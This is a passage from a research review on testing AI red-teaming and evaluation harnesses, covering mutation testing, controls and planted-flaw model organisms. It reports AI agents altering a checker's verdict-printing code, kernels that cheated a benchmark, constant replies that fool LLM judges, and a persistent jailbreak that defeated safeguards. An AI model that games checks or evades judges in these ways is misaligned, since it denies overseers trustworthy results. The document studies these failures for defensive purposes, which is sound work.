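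Hardware benchmarks have similar gaps. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) examined RTLLM v2.0, a public benchmark in which models write descriptions of digital circuits. A program called a testbench simulates each circuit and checks its outputs. Bhadra mutated the reference solutions for 46 of the 50 designs, and the testbenches caught 440 of 775 mutants (56.8%). Thirty-three of the 46 testbenches caught less than 95% of their mutants. Three caught none, and two of those three missed a circuit with an inverted output.

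The median testbench caught all the mutants in the one-third of designs with the fewest mutants and 61.4% in the one-third with the most, so small samples do not explain the result.

A checker can be reliable for one kind of fault and miss others entirely. *PDFa11yMut* (Jain, 2026) tested three programs that check whether screen readers can handle a PDF file. All three caught the four files with a heading at the wrong level, but none caught any of the 14 files in which text would reach a screen reader in the wrong order or not at all. Some of these faults require human judgement to detect, so the checkers' developers may never have intended to check for them automatically, but a user who sees a clean result may not know that.

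Real mistakes get past fixed tests too. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 4,487 solutions by AI coding agents that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks. They found that 1,545 (34.4%) violated a requirement of the task. For each of these, they had a test that the official solution passes and the agent's solution fails. A language model decided whether the task required the tested behaviour, so some verdicts may be debatable.

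### Which mutants count, and when correct code fails

Du and colleagues counted a KernelBench mutant only if they had a witness, an input on which the mutant fails and the correct kernel passes. This rule excludes equivalent mutants, but it also excludes real faults that no comparison of outputs can reveal, such as a write past the end of an array into unused memory.

Without witnesses, testbenches can seem to catch a larger share of mutants than they do, as Bhadra's work shows. Before auditing RTLLM, Bhadra wrote 60 hardware tasks and required each testbench to catch at least 95% of its mutants. All 60 seemed to meet this standard at first, but Bhadra had excluded some mutants after reasoning from the code that they were equivalent to the original. When Bhadra ran 72 of the excluded mutants, the testbenches caught 36, so those 36 could not have been equivalent. With the excluded mutants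 restored, only 49 testbenches met the standard. Bhadra then stopped counting mutants that only a separate formal check had caught, which left 46.

The RTLLM results could be wrong in the other direction. Bhadra did not show that each surviving mutant behaves differently from the original on some input, so some survivors may be equivalent to the original, and the testbenches may be better than 56.8% suggests. The inverted outputs are plainly faults, so this doubt doesn't apply to them.

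A checker can also catch more faults simply by rejecting more code, including correct code. Du and colleagues tried a published method that draws test inputs from a very wide range of sizes. It detected 86.2% of the faults in a slightly larger set of mutants, but rejected correct kernels 107 times.

The rejections came from rounding, which differs slightly between correct kernels that add the same numbers in a different order. When large positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, the total is small, and so is the allowed error, but the rounding differences remain large. The recipe's inventors had released no code, so Du and colleagues reconstructed the recipe from its description, and the original may behave differently. They had already reconstructed another test incorrectly, by guessing that its inputs were much larger than they were.

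Sometimes even a benchmark's reference solution fails. One RTLLM testbench requires a division circuit to return 1 for 123 divided by 123, but the reference circuit returns something else. In two KernelBench problems, the official reference's output differs from a more precise calculation of the same output by more than the tolerance allows. Tests can't reliably grade submissions to these problems until someone corrects the reference or the problem.

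### Rejections that no test had triggered

In an August 2026 study, Hill planted faults in a checker's own code. The checker verifies bundles of evidence, which in practice are mostly AI evaluation results. Each bundle contains headline numbers and the files used to calculate them. The checker recalculates the numbers from the files and rejects the bundle if they don't match the headline numbers.

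An outside engineer, Giulio D'Erme, got the verifier to accept a false bundle that claimed 9,999 verdicts when the real evidence contained 3. D'Erme replaced the evidence file with the four characters "null" and updated the file's checksum to match. The verifier had nothing to compare with the claimed count, so it found no mismatch and reported a pass. Hill calls this a vacuous pass.

D'Erme also wrote a fix, which Hill adopted. Hill then found four more ways to forge a bundle. The simplest was to capitalise the first letter of the failed tests' severity labels, for instance changing "critical" to "Critical". The verifier calculated a vulnerability score by weighting each failed security test by its severity, and it gave unknown labels a weight of zero, so this change lowered the score from 0.45 to 0. Another was to omit identifying fields. The verifier rejected a bundle if these fields were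 wrong, but accepted it if they were missing.

To find out how common such gaps were, Hill listed the 112 statements in the verifier that reject a bundle for a particular reason. Hill deleted them one at a time and reran the 114 unit tests and 16 falsified bundles. These checks detected only 37 of the 112 deletions, a mutation score of 0.330.

Some of the 75 statements might have been impossible to trigger, in which case no test could have caught their deletion. Hill later found only five such lines in the whole program, which suggests that this was rare.

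Hill wrote the falsified bundles to prove that the verifier could reject a bundle. Used alone, they caught only 10 of the 112 deletions. They could have caught at most 16, because each bundle gives a single yes or no, and deleting a statement changes that result only if no other statement also rejects the bundle. A set of known forgeries therefore covers at most one rejection statement per forgery.

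### Does fixing known bugs reveal unknown ones?

Hill fixed the four defects and added a falsified bundle for each. The fixes required seven new rejection statements, and the tests now caught 39 of 119 deletions, a score of 0.328. They still caught 37 of the original 112, so they had not become any better at protecting the rest of the verifier.

Hill then wrote 75 tests, one for each deletion that had survived at the start, and the score rose to 112/119, or 0.941. Much of this gain follows from the method, because each test requires the exact reasons for rejecting a bundle and so must fail when someone deletes the statement that gives the reason. Writing 75 tests is also far more work than writing four. The comparison therefore shows that testing every rejection catches deleted rejection statements, but not that the new tests would catch other kinds of fault.

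Better evidence that the measurement is useful came later, when Hill added a new comparison without testing it. The score dropped below the minimum Hill had set, so the automated tests failed.

A later version of the verifier had a perfect score of 143/143, yet D'Erme got it to accept a bundle in which an evidence file was only a link to a file outside the bundle. The verifier had no statement that rejected such links, so Hill's method had nothing to delete. The method had missed one of the four earlier defects for the same reason.

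All of these numbers come from one system, which Hill measured alone. Hill also wrote the verifier, its tests, the measuring tool and the paper, and the bundles came from Hill's own projects. D'Erme's audit is the only outside evidence.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a different system. AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote programs that check the answers of automated solvers, such as a claim that no attack on a network exists. Mathematical proofs establish that these checkers accept only correct answers. Unproved tools keep the agents from breaking the rules, for example by editing a specification or hiding a gap in a proof.

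Philipp planted faults in the system to see which ones got through. The checkers and a related program that validates translations stopped all 44 false proofs and faulty translations. The ordinary tools let through 14 of 17 faults, including all seven vacuous tests, such as an empty test and one that compares a file with itself.

After Philipp's repairs, the tools stopped all 17 faults, but the repairs had targeted those same faults. At least one repair did not stop new ones. An AI agent had altered the function that prints the verdict, and Philipp's first repair blocked that change. An outside reviewer then found two other ways to print a false verdict despite the repair, so Philipp had to protect the whole file instead of just the function.

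In KernelBench-Verified, other researchers tightened the KernelBench check after finding AI-written kernels that cheated it, adding four hidden sets of inputs and making the tolerance ten times stricter. Du and colleagues found that these changes raised the detection rate by 8.5 points, 4.0 from the inputs and 4.5 from the tolerance. The new inputs change the size of the numbers but not how many there are, so the code for leftover elements still doesn't run, however many inputs of this kind are added.

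Du and colleagues detected more faults when they used their mutants to choose the inputs. Two chosen inputs per problem detected 98.0% of the faults, compared with 83.1% for the five official inputs. Two inputs still detected 94.8% of the mutants that had not been used to choose them.

Du and colleagues also asked a language model to write inputs for 1,154 mutants that had survived the official check. The inputs caught 42.9% of these mutants when the model had only a general warning that tests may miss subtle bugs, 57.3% when it had examples of the mutants themselves, and 61.0% when it had a description of the main kinds of fault. The last condition had an advantage because they collected more sets of inputs for it, but the model did not need to see the specific bugs to do well.

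These results suggest that fixing a bug protects against other bugs only if the fix addresses the whole class of faults. A test for one forged bundle or one altered function mostly protects against that case alone.

### Measuring tools that measured nothing

Hill's false score of 100%, mentioned in the previous section, came from the first measurement after the four repairs. The repairs had correctly made the verifier stricter, which caused two tests to fail before Hill deleted anything. Because those tests were already failing, the tool counted all 119 deletions as detected.

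This was one of seven times that Hill's own tools reported success without measuring anything. In another, a script reported that the verifier had rejected all 16 falsified bundles when the verifier had never started. The script counted any error code as a rejection. Four of the seven failures occurred in tools that Hill had built to find this kind of defect.

Bhadra's tool had the same flaw. If a folder of hidden tests was missing, every mutant failed with the same setup error, and the tool reported that the testbench had caught 100% of them. Bhadra also found that running many simulations at once could inflate the score, because slow mutants timed out and counted as caught.

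Both authors now run the unmodified program first and stop if it fails. This catches a test that always fails but not one that always passes. Bhadra therefore also tried the tool on a testbench that accepts every circuit and confirmed that the testbench scored 0%.

A checker can also reach the right verdict and report the wrong one. In an early version of Philipp's system, the proofs covered the checker's decision but not the code that printed it. Swapping two lines made the program print "verified" for every proof it had rejected, yet the altered program still passed formal verification. All six mutants of this kind that Philipp tried passed too. After the agents extended the proofs to the code that chooses which verdict to print, verification caught these six and 17 others.

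### Planting faults in what a judge reads

In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) used mutants to measure language-model judges and compared the results with human assessments. The judges list faults in class diagrams, which show the main concepts in a software system and how they relate. A diagram for a clinic might connect patients, doctors and appointments. Each diagram comes with a written description of the system. The task has no answer key because two good engineers can draw different diagrams from the same description, but it is fairly easy to make a good diagram worse.

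The team made 547 mutants from 50 diagrams, using 11 kinds of change such as deleting a class or adding an unrelated one. Six judges (three models with two prompts each) reviewed all of them. A mutant counted as killed if one of the problems the judge listed was close enough in meaning to the planted fault. A small language model made this comparison. In a check against 209 hand-labelled cases, 86% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 95% of the true ones.

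The judges killed 82.4% of the mutants overall. They detected 97.8% of the attributes added from an unrelated subject, but only 62.3% of the missing attributes. Missing classes and relations were also harder to detect than unrelated additions.

The six judges listed 428 problems for ten unmodified diagrams. Two human annotators labelled each problem as valid, invalid or uncertain. They agreed on only 65% of the problems, and another annotator settled the rest.

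| Model | Planted faults detected | Listed problems that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87.1% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.6% | 35.5% |
| Gemma 4 (small version) | 73.4% | 31.6% |

Both methods ranked the three models in the same order and favoured the more detailed prompt. Across the six judges, each a combination of model and prompt, the methods agreed on which was better in 11 of 15 pairs, with a correlation of 0.624. This is weak evidence because, with only six judges, two unrelated rankings would agree on at least 11 pairs about 14% of the time.

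The mutants measure how many planted faults a judge finds, while the human labels measure how many of its complaints are justified. A judge that lists many problems is more likely to include the planted one. GPT-5 mini found almost as many planted faults as GPT-5.3-Codex, but nearly two thirds of its complaints about unmodified diagrams were wrong.

A red-teaming judge that flags too many replies would score well on planted harmful replies but inflate the attack success rate (ASR) of a safe model. The test set therefore needs harmless replies as well.

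Experiments like this one also leave out the code that delivers the text to the judge. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) argues more generally that an evaluation depends on the judge's input as well as on the judge. A judge could catch every mutant in a separate test and still receive cut-off replies in the real harness.

### What should carry over to a red-teaming harness

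No published study appears to have mutated a red-teaming harness. The closest, *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026), covers systems in which several AI agents share a task and each may use only certain tools. Its 1,084 mutants alter these arrangements, for instance by removing a restriction. The best ordinary set of tests scored 0.717 when any change in how the agents worked together counted as detection, but 0.559 when only a forbidden tool call counted. The mutants are faults in the system under test rather than in the code that scores it, so the study does not measure how well a harness's own tests detect faults in the harness.

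The percentages in these studies should not be generalized, because they depend on which faults the researchers planted. In *EduPluginBench*, Kadir (2026) found that a set of additional checks raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points on 1,440 mutants of plugins for educational software. Kadir also tried a general-purpose detector on 16 real vulnerabilities in the learning platform Moodle, and it found none. This detector was not one of the additional checks, so the result does not contradict the gain, but it leaves open whether success with planted faults extends to real ones.

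The reasons faults escape are more likely to carry over to harnesses. Boundary faults survive in KernelBench because the official inputs never reach the code for leftover elements. An ordinary harness run may never reach the code for timeouts, blocked requests and judge crashes, so that code is just as easy to leave untested. Arithmetic faults should be easier to catch in a harness too. If a stub model produces 30 successes in 200 requests, most wrong operators in the final calculation will give something other than 15%.

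The all-zeros kernel also has a close counterpart in a harness that always prints an ASR of 0%. If a developer tests this harness on stored replies with a known ASR of 1.5% and accepts any result within 2 points, it passes. This is most likely to happen with safe models, whose ASR is low. The developer can avoid it by requiring exactly 1.5%, which is possible because the replies and labels are stored.

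Vacuous passes should carry over best to evaluation harnesses, because they depend on how a program handles missing data rather than on its subject. If a harness finds no replies to grade and divides 0 successes by 200 requests, it prints an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. Hill's method also works on such code with little change. The tester deletes one statement at a time, choosing those that stop the run or report an error, and checks whether any test fails.

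Philipp's strongest result, that the proved checkers stopped every planted fault, applies to only part of a harness. A developer could prove that the code counts each request once and never drops a reply. But a proof needs an exact specification, and nobody has one for whether a reply is harmful. The judge would still need tests with labelled replies, including replies whose harmfulness depends on what they leave out. If red-teaming judges have the same weakness as the class-diagram judges, they will detect an added dangerous sentence more reliably than a missing step that makes a set of instructions useless.

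## Control tests with targets whose behaviour is known in advance

A laboratory that tests blood for a virus usually adds two control samples to each batch. The negative control contains no virus, so a positive result means something has contaminated the equipment. The positive control contains a known amount of virus, so a negative result means the test isn't working.

A red-teaming harness can have a negative control, which is a target model that never gives harmful help, so the attack success rate (ASR) should be 0%. It can also have a positive control, which is a target with a known weakness that the harness should find. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares such flawed models to the mice in which medical researchers induce a disease before testing a treatment.

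Controls can test the attack itself, unlike tests on stored replies. If the attack makes too few attempts, or its search for a good prompt gets stuck, the ASR will be low even if the rest of the code works and the judge labels every reply correctly. A stub model that complies as soon as it sees the attack text cannot reveal these faults, because the attack doesn't have to search for anything.

### Targets that should score zero

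The simplest negative control is a program that refuses every request in the same words. If the harness reports an ASR of 4% for it on 200 requests, the judge or the code has counted eight refusals as successes. An ASR of 0% is limited evidence that the harness works, because the test covers only one reply text and a harness that always reports 0% would also pass.

A program that repeats every prompt is a harder test. It gives no help, so it should also score 0%, but a keyword rule would count most of its replies as successes. Running this control first could have exposed the problem Nguyen and colleagues found with translated requests.

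The number of trials limits what a zero can prove. If n independent harmless replies produce no false alarm, the judge's long-run false-alarm rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 200 replies this is 1.5%, so false alarms alone could still explain a reported ASR of 1%.

Tests of safeguards need harmless inputs for a similar reason. A screen that refuses everything would look perfect in a red-teaming test, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out. The paper describes a screen for risky genetic designs that refused none of 288 legitimate research requests. If the requests are independent, this puts the upper limit on its rate of wrongful refusals at 1.03%.

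### Constant replies that beat real models

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested three benchmarks of general helpfulness with a "null model", a program that gives the same reply to every instruction. In one of them, AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a reference model's answers and picks the better answer to each. A constant reply answers none of the instructions, so it should almost never win.

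| Benchmark | Best constant reply | Best verified model in October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score from 1 to 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The team designed this reply to confuse the judge. They had first tried ordinary constant replies, such as one that praises its own accuracy, but these won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. A developer who used only those as a negative control would have concluded that the judge was sound.

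The result also depends on the judge. An early, handwritten version of the reply scored 76.8% with the GPT-4 judge but only 2.9% and 0.4% with two Llama 3 judges. After an automated search improved it, the reply scored over 95% with both Llama judges. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the control when they change judges, even if the previous judge passed it.

An ordinary model is unlikely to write such a reply by accident, so the experiment is evidence that people can cheat these benchmarks, not that published scores are wrong. Much simpler text can also fool some judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports false positive rates as high as 80% for replies such as a single colon or the words "Thought process:", from judges that had a reference answer to compare with each reply. Near-empty replies can occur by accident, for instance when a harness cuts off a reply, so they belong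 in any set of negative controls.

### Agents that do nothing

For benchmarks that test AI agents, the equivalent control is an agent that takes no action. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran such an agent on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents for airlines and shops. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, on which an agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35%.

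The agent passed because some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules do not allow anyone to change. The benchmark counts such a task as solved if the database ends unchanged. That is the right outcome, but an agent can reach it without reading the rules. A score of 35% could therefore come from solving difficult tasks or from doing nothing on impossible ones. Reporting scores for possible and impossible tasks separately would distinguish the two.

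*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a later check of the same scoring program. An empty record passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%, slightly below the 6% that Zhu and colleagues had reported. The program gave full marks to a correct record and none to a copy with one wrong database entry. The comparison therefore works, and the empty record passes because of the choice of tasks.

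Zhu and colleagues found a different fault in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Its language-model judge accepted an empty reply for tasks whose correct answer is "N/A". They used such lessons to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, in which they ask developers to report a trivial agent's score and to supply an automatic solver that proves the tasks can be solved. They assessed ten popular benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven and flawed scoring in seven; some had both.

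Checking that tasks can be solved also exposed a fault in CVE-Bench, which measures how well agents attack web applications. In trial runs, agents succeeded every time at one kind of attack, so a bug was likely. They could contact a forbidden server directly instead of tricking the application into contacting it. Closing this shortcut lowered the agents' success rate by 10%.

Some newer benchmarks include such controls from the start. A do-nothing agent passed none of the 397 tasks in *MultiVerse* (2026). *Incident-Arena* (2026), in which agents repair failing software systems, has controls for both success and failure. On each of 17 tasks, a scripted repair scored 1.0 and a do-nothing agent scored 0.0. Every experiment repeats both runs, which would reveal if a later change broke the scoring.

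An agent that does nothing should get a perfect score on a safety test, so this control cannot detect a harness that never delivers its tasks. Detecting this fault requires a target known to misbehave.

### Deciding what the control should score

A control's correct score can be above zero. *CogArena* (2026) has agents take part in psychology experiments, and its control presses random valid keys. This control averages 31.31 points overall and always gets full marks for reaching the end. The important test is whether random key presses can pass checks meant to detect particular behaviour. In an early run, they passed four of these checks too easily, so the developers tightened two, replaced one and dropped one.

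The tester should write down the expected score before running the control. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a test of a grading rubric on five chatbots whose behaviour was fixed in advance. Of 16 predictions about their scores, 13 were right. The three wrong predictions concerned a chatbot that refused everything. For example, it was expected to score well on restraint in giving advice but scored 2.00, below the 2.40 of a chatbot that pushed advice on users.

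The paper treats the three failures as evidence that the rubric works, because the rubric distinguishes a caring reply that holds back advice from a cold refusal. This may be right, but almost any result can be explained after the fact. To test this explanation, the researchers could add a warm chatbot that also gives no advice and predict that it will score well.

Another option is to put control requests into an ordinary run instead of using a special target. *RefusalBench* (2026) has 15 biology requests that any model should refuse at least 95% of the time, and sends each one five times to each of 19 models. This takes little extra work and tests the harness as it normally runs. But if a model answers many of these requests, the fault could be in the model or in the harness, because the model's behaviour isn't known for certain in advance, as it is with a purpose-built target.

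### A classifier with a guaranteed weakness

The best-developed positive control comes from research on image classifiers. A change to an image can make a classifier give the wrong label even if the change is too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example. Many have proposed defences, which they usually test by attacking them. If the attack finds no adversarial example, either there is none or the attack is too weak.

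Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a test that separates these explanations. It changes the classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists, and then runs the original attack on it. Let x_c be a test image, d the distance between two images, and ε the largest change the attacker may make. The test has five steps:

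1. Create many slightly changed copies of x_c. Some are well inside the permitted distance, and the others are exactly at its limit:

$$X_{\text{inner}} = \{x : d(x_c, x) < \xi\varepsilon\}, \qquad X_{\text{limit}} = \{x : d(x_c, x) = \varepsilon\}, \qquad 0 < \xi < 1$$

2. Run all the copies through the defended classifier, but stop before its last layer. This part, f*, turns each image into a list of numbers and stays unchanged.
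3. Train a new last layer, g, to label x_c and the inner copies 0 and the copies at the limit 1. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Combine the two parts into a new classifier, h(x) = g(f*(x)). It labels x_c as 0 and every copy at the limit as 1, so each of those copies is an adversarial example that the attacker is allowed to use.
5. Run the original attack on h and record whether it finds any adversarial example.

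The score is the share of images for which the attack succeeds. A perfect attack scores 1.0, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also try about as many random changes as the attack makes. If random changes succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to measure the attack's quality.

### Eleven failures in thirteen evaluations

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 peer-reviewed defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. In one case, the attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images, although every image had one. A bug in the evaluation code let part of the classifier change during the attack. After the team fixed the bug and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack's success rate rose to 100%. The corrected attack then lowered the defended classifier's accuracy from the published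 60.15% to 1% or less.

Another defence adds a detector that rejects suspicious images, but the original attack did not account for the detector. A new attack that did account for it scored 0.99 on the test and lowered accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Other researchers had already broken 11 of the 13 defences, and the team broke the other two, so every original evaluation in the sample was flawed. The test caught 11 of these 13 flawed evaluations (85%), which doesn't mean that 85% of all published evaluations are too weak. With only 13 cases, the test's long-run detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 98%.

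The two evaluations that wrongly passed show limits of the method. One used a working attack incorrectly. The attack tried to change whatever label the classifier had given, even a wrong one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test could not reveal this because the modified classifier never mislabels the starting image. In the other evaluation, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the planted weakness was too easy to find.

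The tester can make the weakness harder to find, for example by training the new layer on more inner copies. If the weakness is too hard to find, even a good attack will fail. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. They then recommend comparing the attack with random changes. On one defence, a harder test lowered the scores of two weak attacks, while a stronger attack kept a perfect score. Passing the test is necessary for a trustworthy evaluation but does not guarantee one.

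### Flaws planted in language models

A language model has no simple equivalent of replacing the last layer, so researchers train a known flaw into it. They call the result a model organism. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes an early experiment from 2025, in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate. Three of the teams found it.

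People cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, but an AI auditor can start afresh each time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. Each behaviour was planted in four models, each trained differently. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right.

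With only a chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to generate varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Success also varied with the training method, averaging 51.3% across the tools on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

These averages hide large differences between flaws. With the chat interface alone, the agent recognised models with a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but recognised models that agree with users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. When it could also read transcripts from an automated auditing tool, the first figure fell to 37 because the transcripts distracted the agent, while the second rose to 41 because they helped it. A harness that finds one planted flaw may therefore miss another.

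All 56 models have a planted flaw, so the success rates do not show how often the agent would wrongly flag a sound model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports both missed detections and false alarms for an agent that looks for harmful fine-tuning. With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the harmful cases when 1% of the harmless ones raised a false alarm, but only 6.2% when no false alarms were allowed. Another set of tools caught 45.3% with no false alarms, so the better set depends on how many false alarms the evaluator can accept.

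Even a 1% false positive rate can make most of the agent's flags wrong. If 100 of 10,000 models had received harmful training, the agent would catch about 56 of them and wrongly flag 99 others.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used both positive and negative controls to test Anthropic's pre-release model audit. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of its tests on the models, and a human auditor who did not know which models were which had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five correctly. Someone guessing at random would do so about 3% of the time, or 10% if they knew there were three saboteurs.

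Working alone, the automated agent exposed only one of the three. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, and its summaries of single transcripts were almost always right. But the evidence disappeared when the agent combined thousands of transcripts into an overall report and average scores. The fault was in the aggregation stage, so a test of the attack or the judge would have missed it.

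Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so the result gives little evidence about models that hide theirs. The two harmless models also behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

A planted flaw also has to appear in the model's behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 *AuditBench* models, which were smaller than those in the main experiment. To pass, a model had to show its flaw in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to do so more often than the original model, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. If a harness finds nothing in one of the other six, this is weak evidence against the harness.

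### Are planted flaws easier to find than natural ones?

The main objection to positive controls is that a planted flaw may not resemble a natural one and could be easier to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models given additional training on a narrow subject, and found that the training leaves traces in their internal activity that reveal the subject. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such traces may make their own models easier to audit than models whose flaws emerged more diffusely.

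A planted flaw could also be harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that planting a flaw can damage the rest of the model. In one set of 19 models, a tool that reads words from a model's internal activity revealed the flaw better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool could therefore fail on a damaged model but work on a normal one. Both studies mostly concern tools that examine a model's internals, so they are only indirect evidence about a red-teaming harness, which has access only to the model's replies.

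The usual reply is that failing an easy control is still informative. If an attack misses a planted flaw that is easier to find than natural ones, nobody should rely on it to find natural flaws, and even an attack that finds the planted flaw may miss them. On this view, the detection rate on planted flaws is an upper limit on the rate for natural ones.

The reply holds only if the planted flaw is at least as easy to find as a real one. In the 2022 study, four of the improved attacks broke real defences but still failed the test, so a failed control does not prove that an attack is useless. A failed control does make a low ASR weaker evidence of safety, but a harmful answer that people have read and confirmed still counts as a successful attack, even if the harness fails its controls.

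Testers can partly answer the objection by planting flaws of different strengths to find the weakest one the harness can detect. An attack that tries 200 independent prompts has an 87% chance of triggering a flaw that responds to one prompt in 100, but only an 18% chance if the flaw responds to one in 1,000. A harness that finds the first flaw and misses the second may have no bug, but an ASR of 0% from it cannot rule out weaknesses as rare as the second. Wang, Bau and Wallace also recommend checking that the flawed model otherwise behaves like the original, so that the auditor has to find the flaw itself and not the damage from planting it.

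## What a tested harness adds to a safety claim

Suppose a harness that has passed its tests and controls records 0 successes in 200 attempts to get harmful help from a new model. The developer wants to conclude that the model is safe enough to release. Testing the harness strengthens part of this argument, but the rest needs other evidence.

### From a low score to a safe model

A low attack success rate (ASR) supports the developer's conclusion only if all five statements in this table are true:

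| Statement | Methods that can support it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The attacks reached the target model | Stubs that log prompts or react to the attack text | Faults that occur only with the live model |
| The attacks were strong enough | Targets with a planted weakness | Whether natural weaknesses are harder to find |
| The judge labelled the replies correctly | Edited replies, constant replies and human labels | Kinds of reply that nobody tried |
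| The harness counted the labels correctly | Metamorphic relations on stored labels | Faults that no relation exposes |
| The test represents real use | None of the methods described so far | Nearly everything |

Mutation testing supports these statements indirectly, by measuring how many planted faults the other tests detect.

The required strength of the attacks depends on the claim. For claims about expert misuse, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends the strongest credible attack within a stated budget. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts built a program that inserted a reusable jailbreak into the conversation and kept it there even after the safeguards blocked a reply. They used it to obtain forbidden content across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied. An ASR of 0% from simple prompts would not have ruled out this attack,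 however well the harness worked.

Evidence about real use has to come from outside the harness. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out that hand-written test prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests, and propose real conversations as a complementary source. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company similarly combines fixed evaluations with adversarial audits and monitoring during training and deployment.

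### No successes in 200 attempts

Even a perfect harness leaves some uncertainty about the true attack success rate, α. If n independent attacks all fail, the upper limit on α is the same as the limit on a judge's false-alarm rate after it labels n harmless replies correctly. For n = 200, that limit is 1.5% with 95% confidence.

The limit is higher if the judge misses some harmful replies. If it catches a share TPR of them, it flags at least TPR × α of all replies, so

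$$\alpha \le \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{\text{TPR}}$$

False alarms don't affect this limit, because the judge flagged nothing. The harness prints an ASR of 0% in every row of this table:

| Attacks that reached the model | Harmful replies the judge catches | Upper limit on the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 1.5% |
| 200 | 76% | 2.0% |
| 120 | 76% | 3.2% |
| 200 | 6% | 25% |
| 0 | Any share | None |

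The 6% is the HarmBench judge's detection rate after Eiras and colleagues added a long harmless passage to each harmful reply. In the last row, no attack reached the model, so the result doesn't measure how well the model resists attacks.

The formula is also valid only if the attempts are independent. If the 200 attempts are 20 wordings each of 10 requests, and all the wordings of a request succeed or fail together, they count as only 10 independent attempts. The limit is then 26%, even with a perfect judge.

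A limit of 1.5% may not be low enough either. If each attempt succeeds 1.5% of the time, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success, or 3,900 if the judge catches 76% of harmful replies. The developer also has to decide what rate is acceptable, which depends on the harm a single success could do.

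### Consistent but wrong

Measurement theorists would object that a harness can pass every metamorphic test and still measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the score from the quantity it is supposed to estimate. In red teaming, that quantity depends on which replies count as harmful, which requests attackers make, and what resources they have. The harness substitutes a judge for the true definition of harm and a sample of requests for the full set. Most metamorphic tests compare a program's outputs with each other, so they cannot show whether these substitutes are good ones.

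For example, an earlier study reported that jailbreaks on political topics succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI prohibited political uses. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests behind this figure and found that one was clearly prohibited by OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Shuffling or duplicating the requests would not reveal this problem, and neither would tests that kill every mutant of the code.

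A comparison can also mislead when both scores are correct. Another study reported an attack success rate of 89% for its new attack and 31% for the older GCG attack. The new attack was scored on the most harmful-looking of 392 replies to each request, while GCG was scored on a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one.

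A software tester can accept all of this and still defend the tests. A failed test can refute a result under whichever definition of harm the researchers prefer, though passing a test cannot prove the result valid. Some tests also check more than consistency. For example, a tester who replaces a refusal with a harmful answer has to decide what counts as harmful, and colleagues can dispute that decision.

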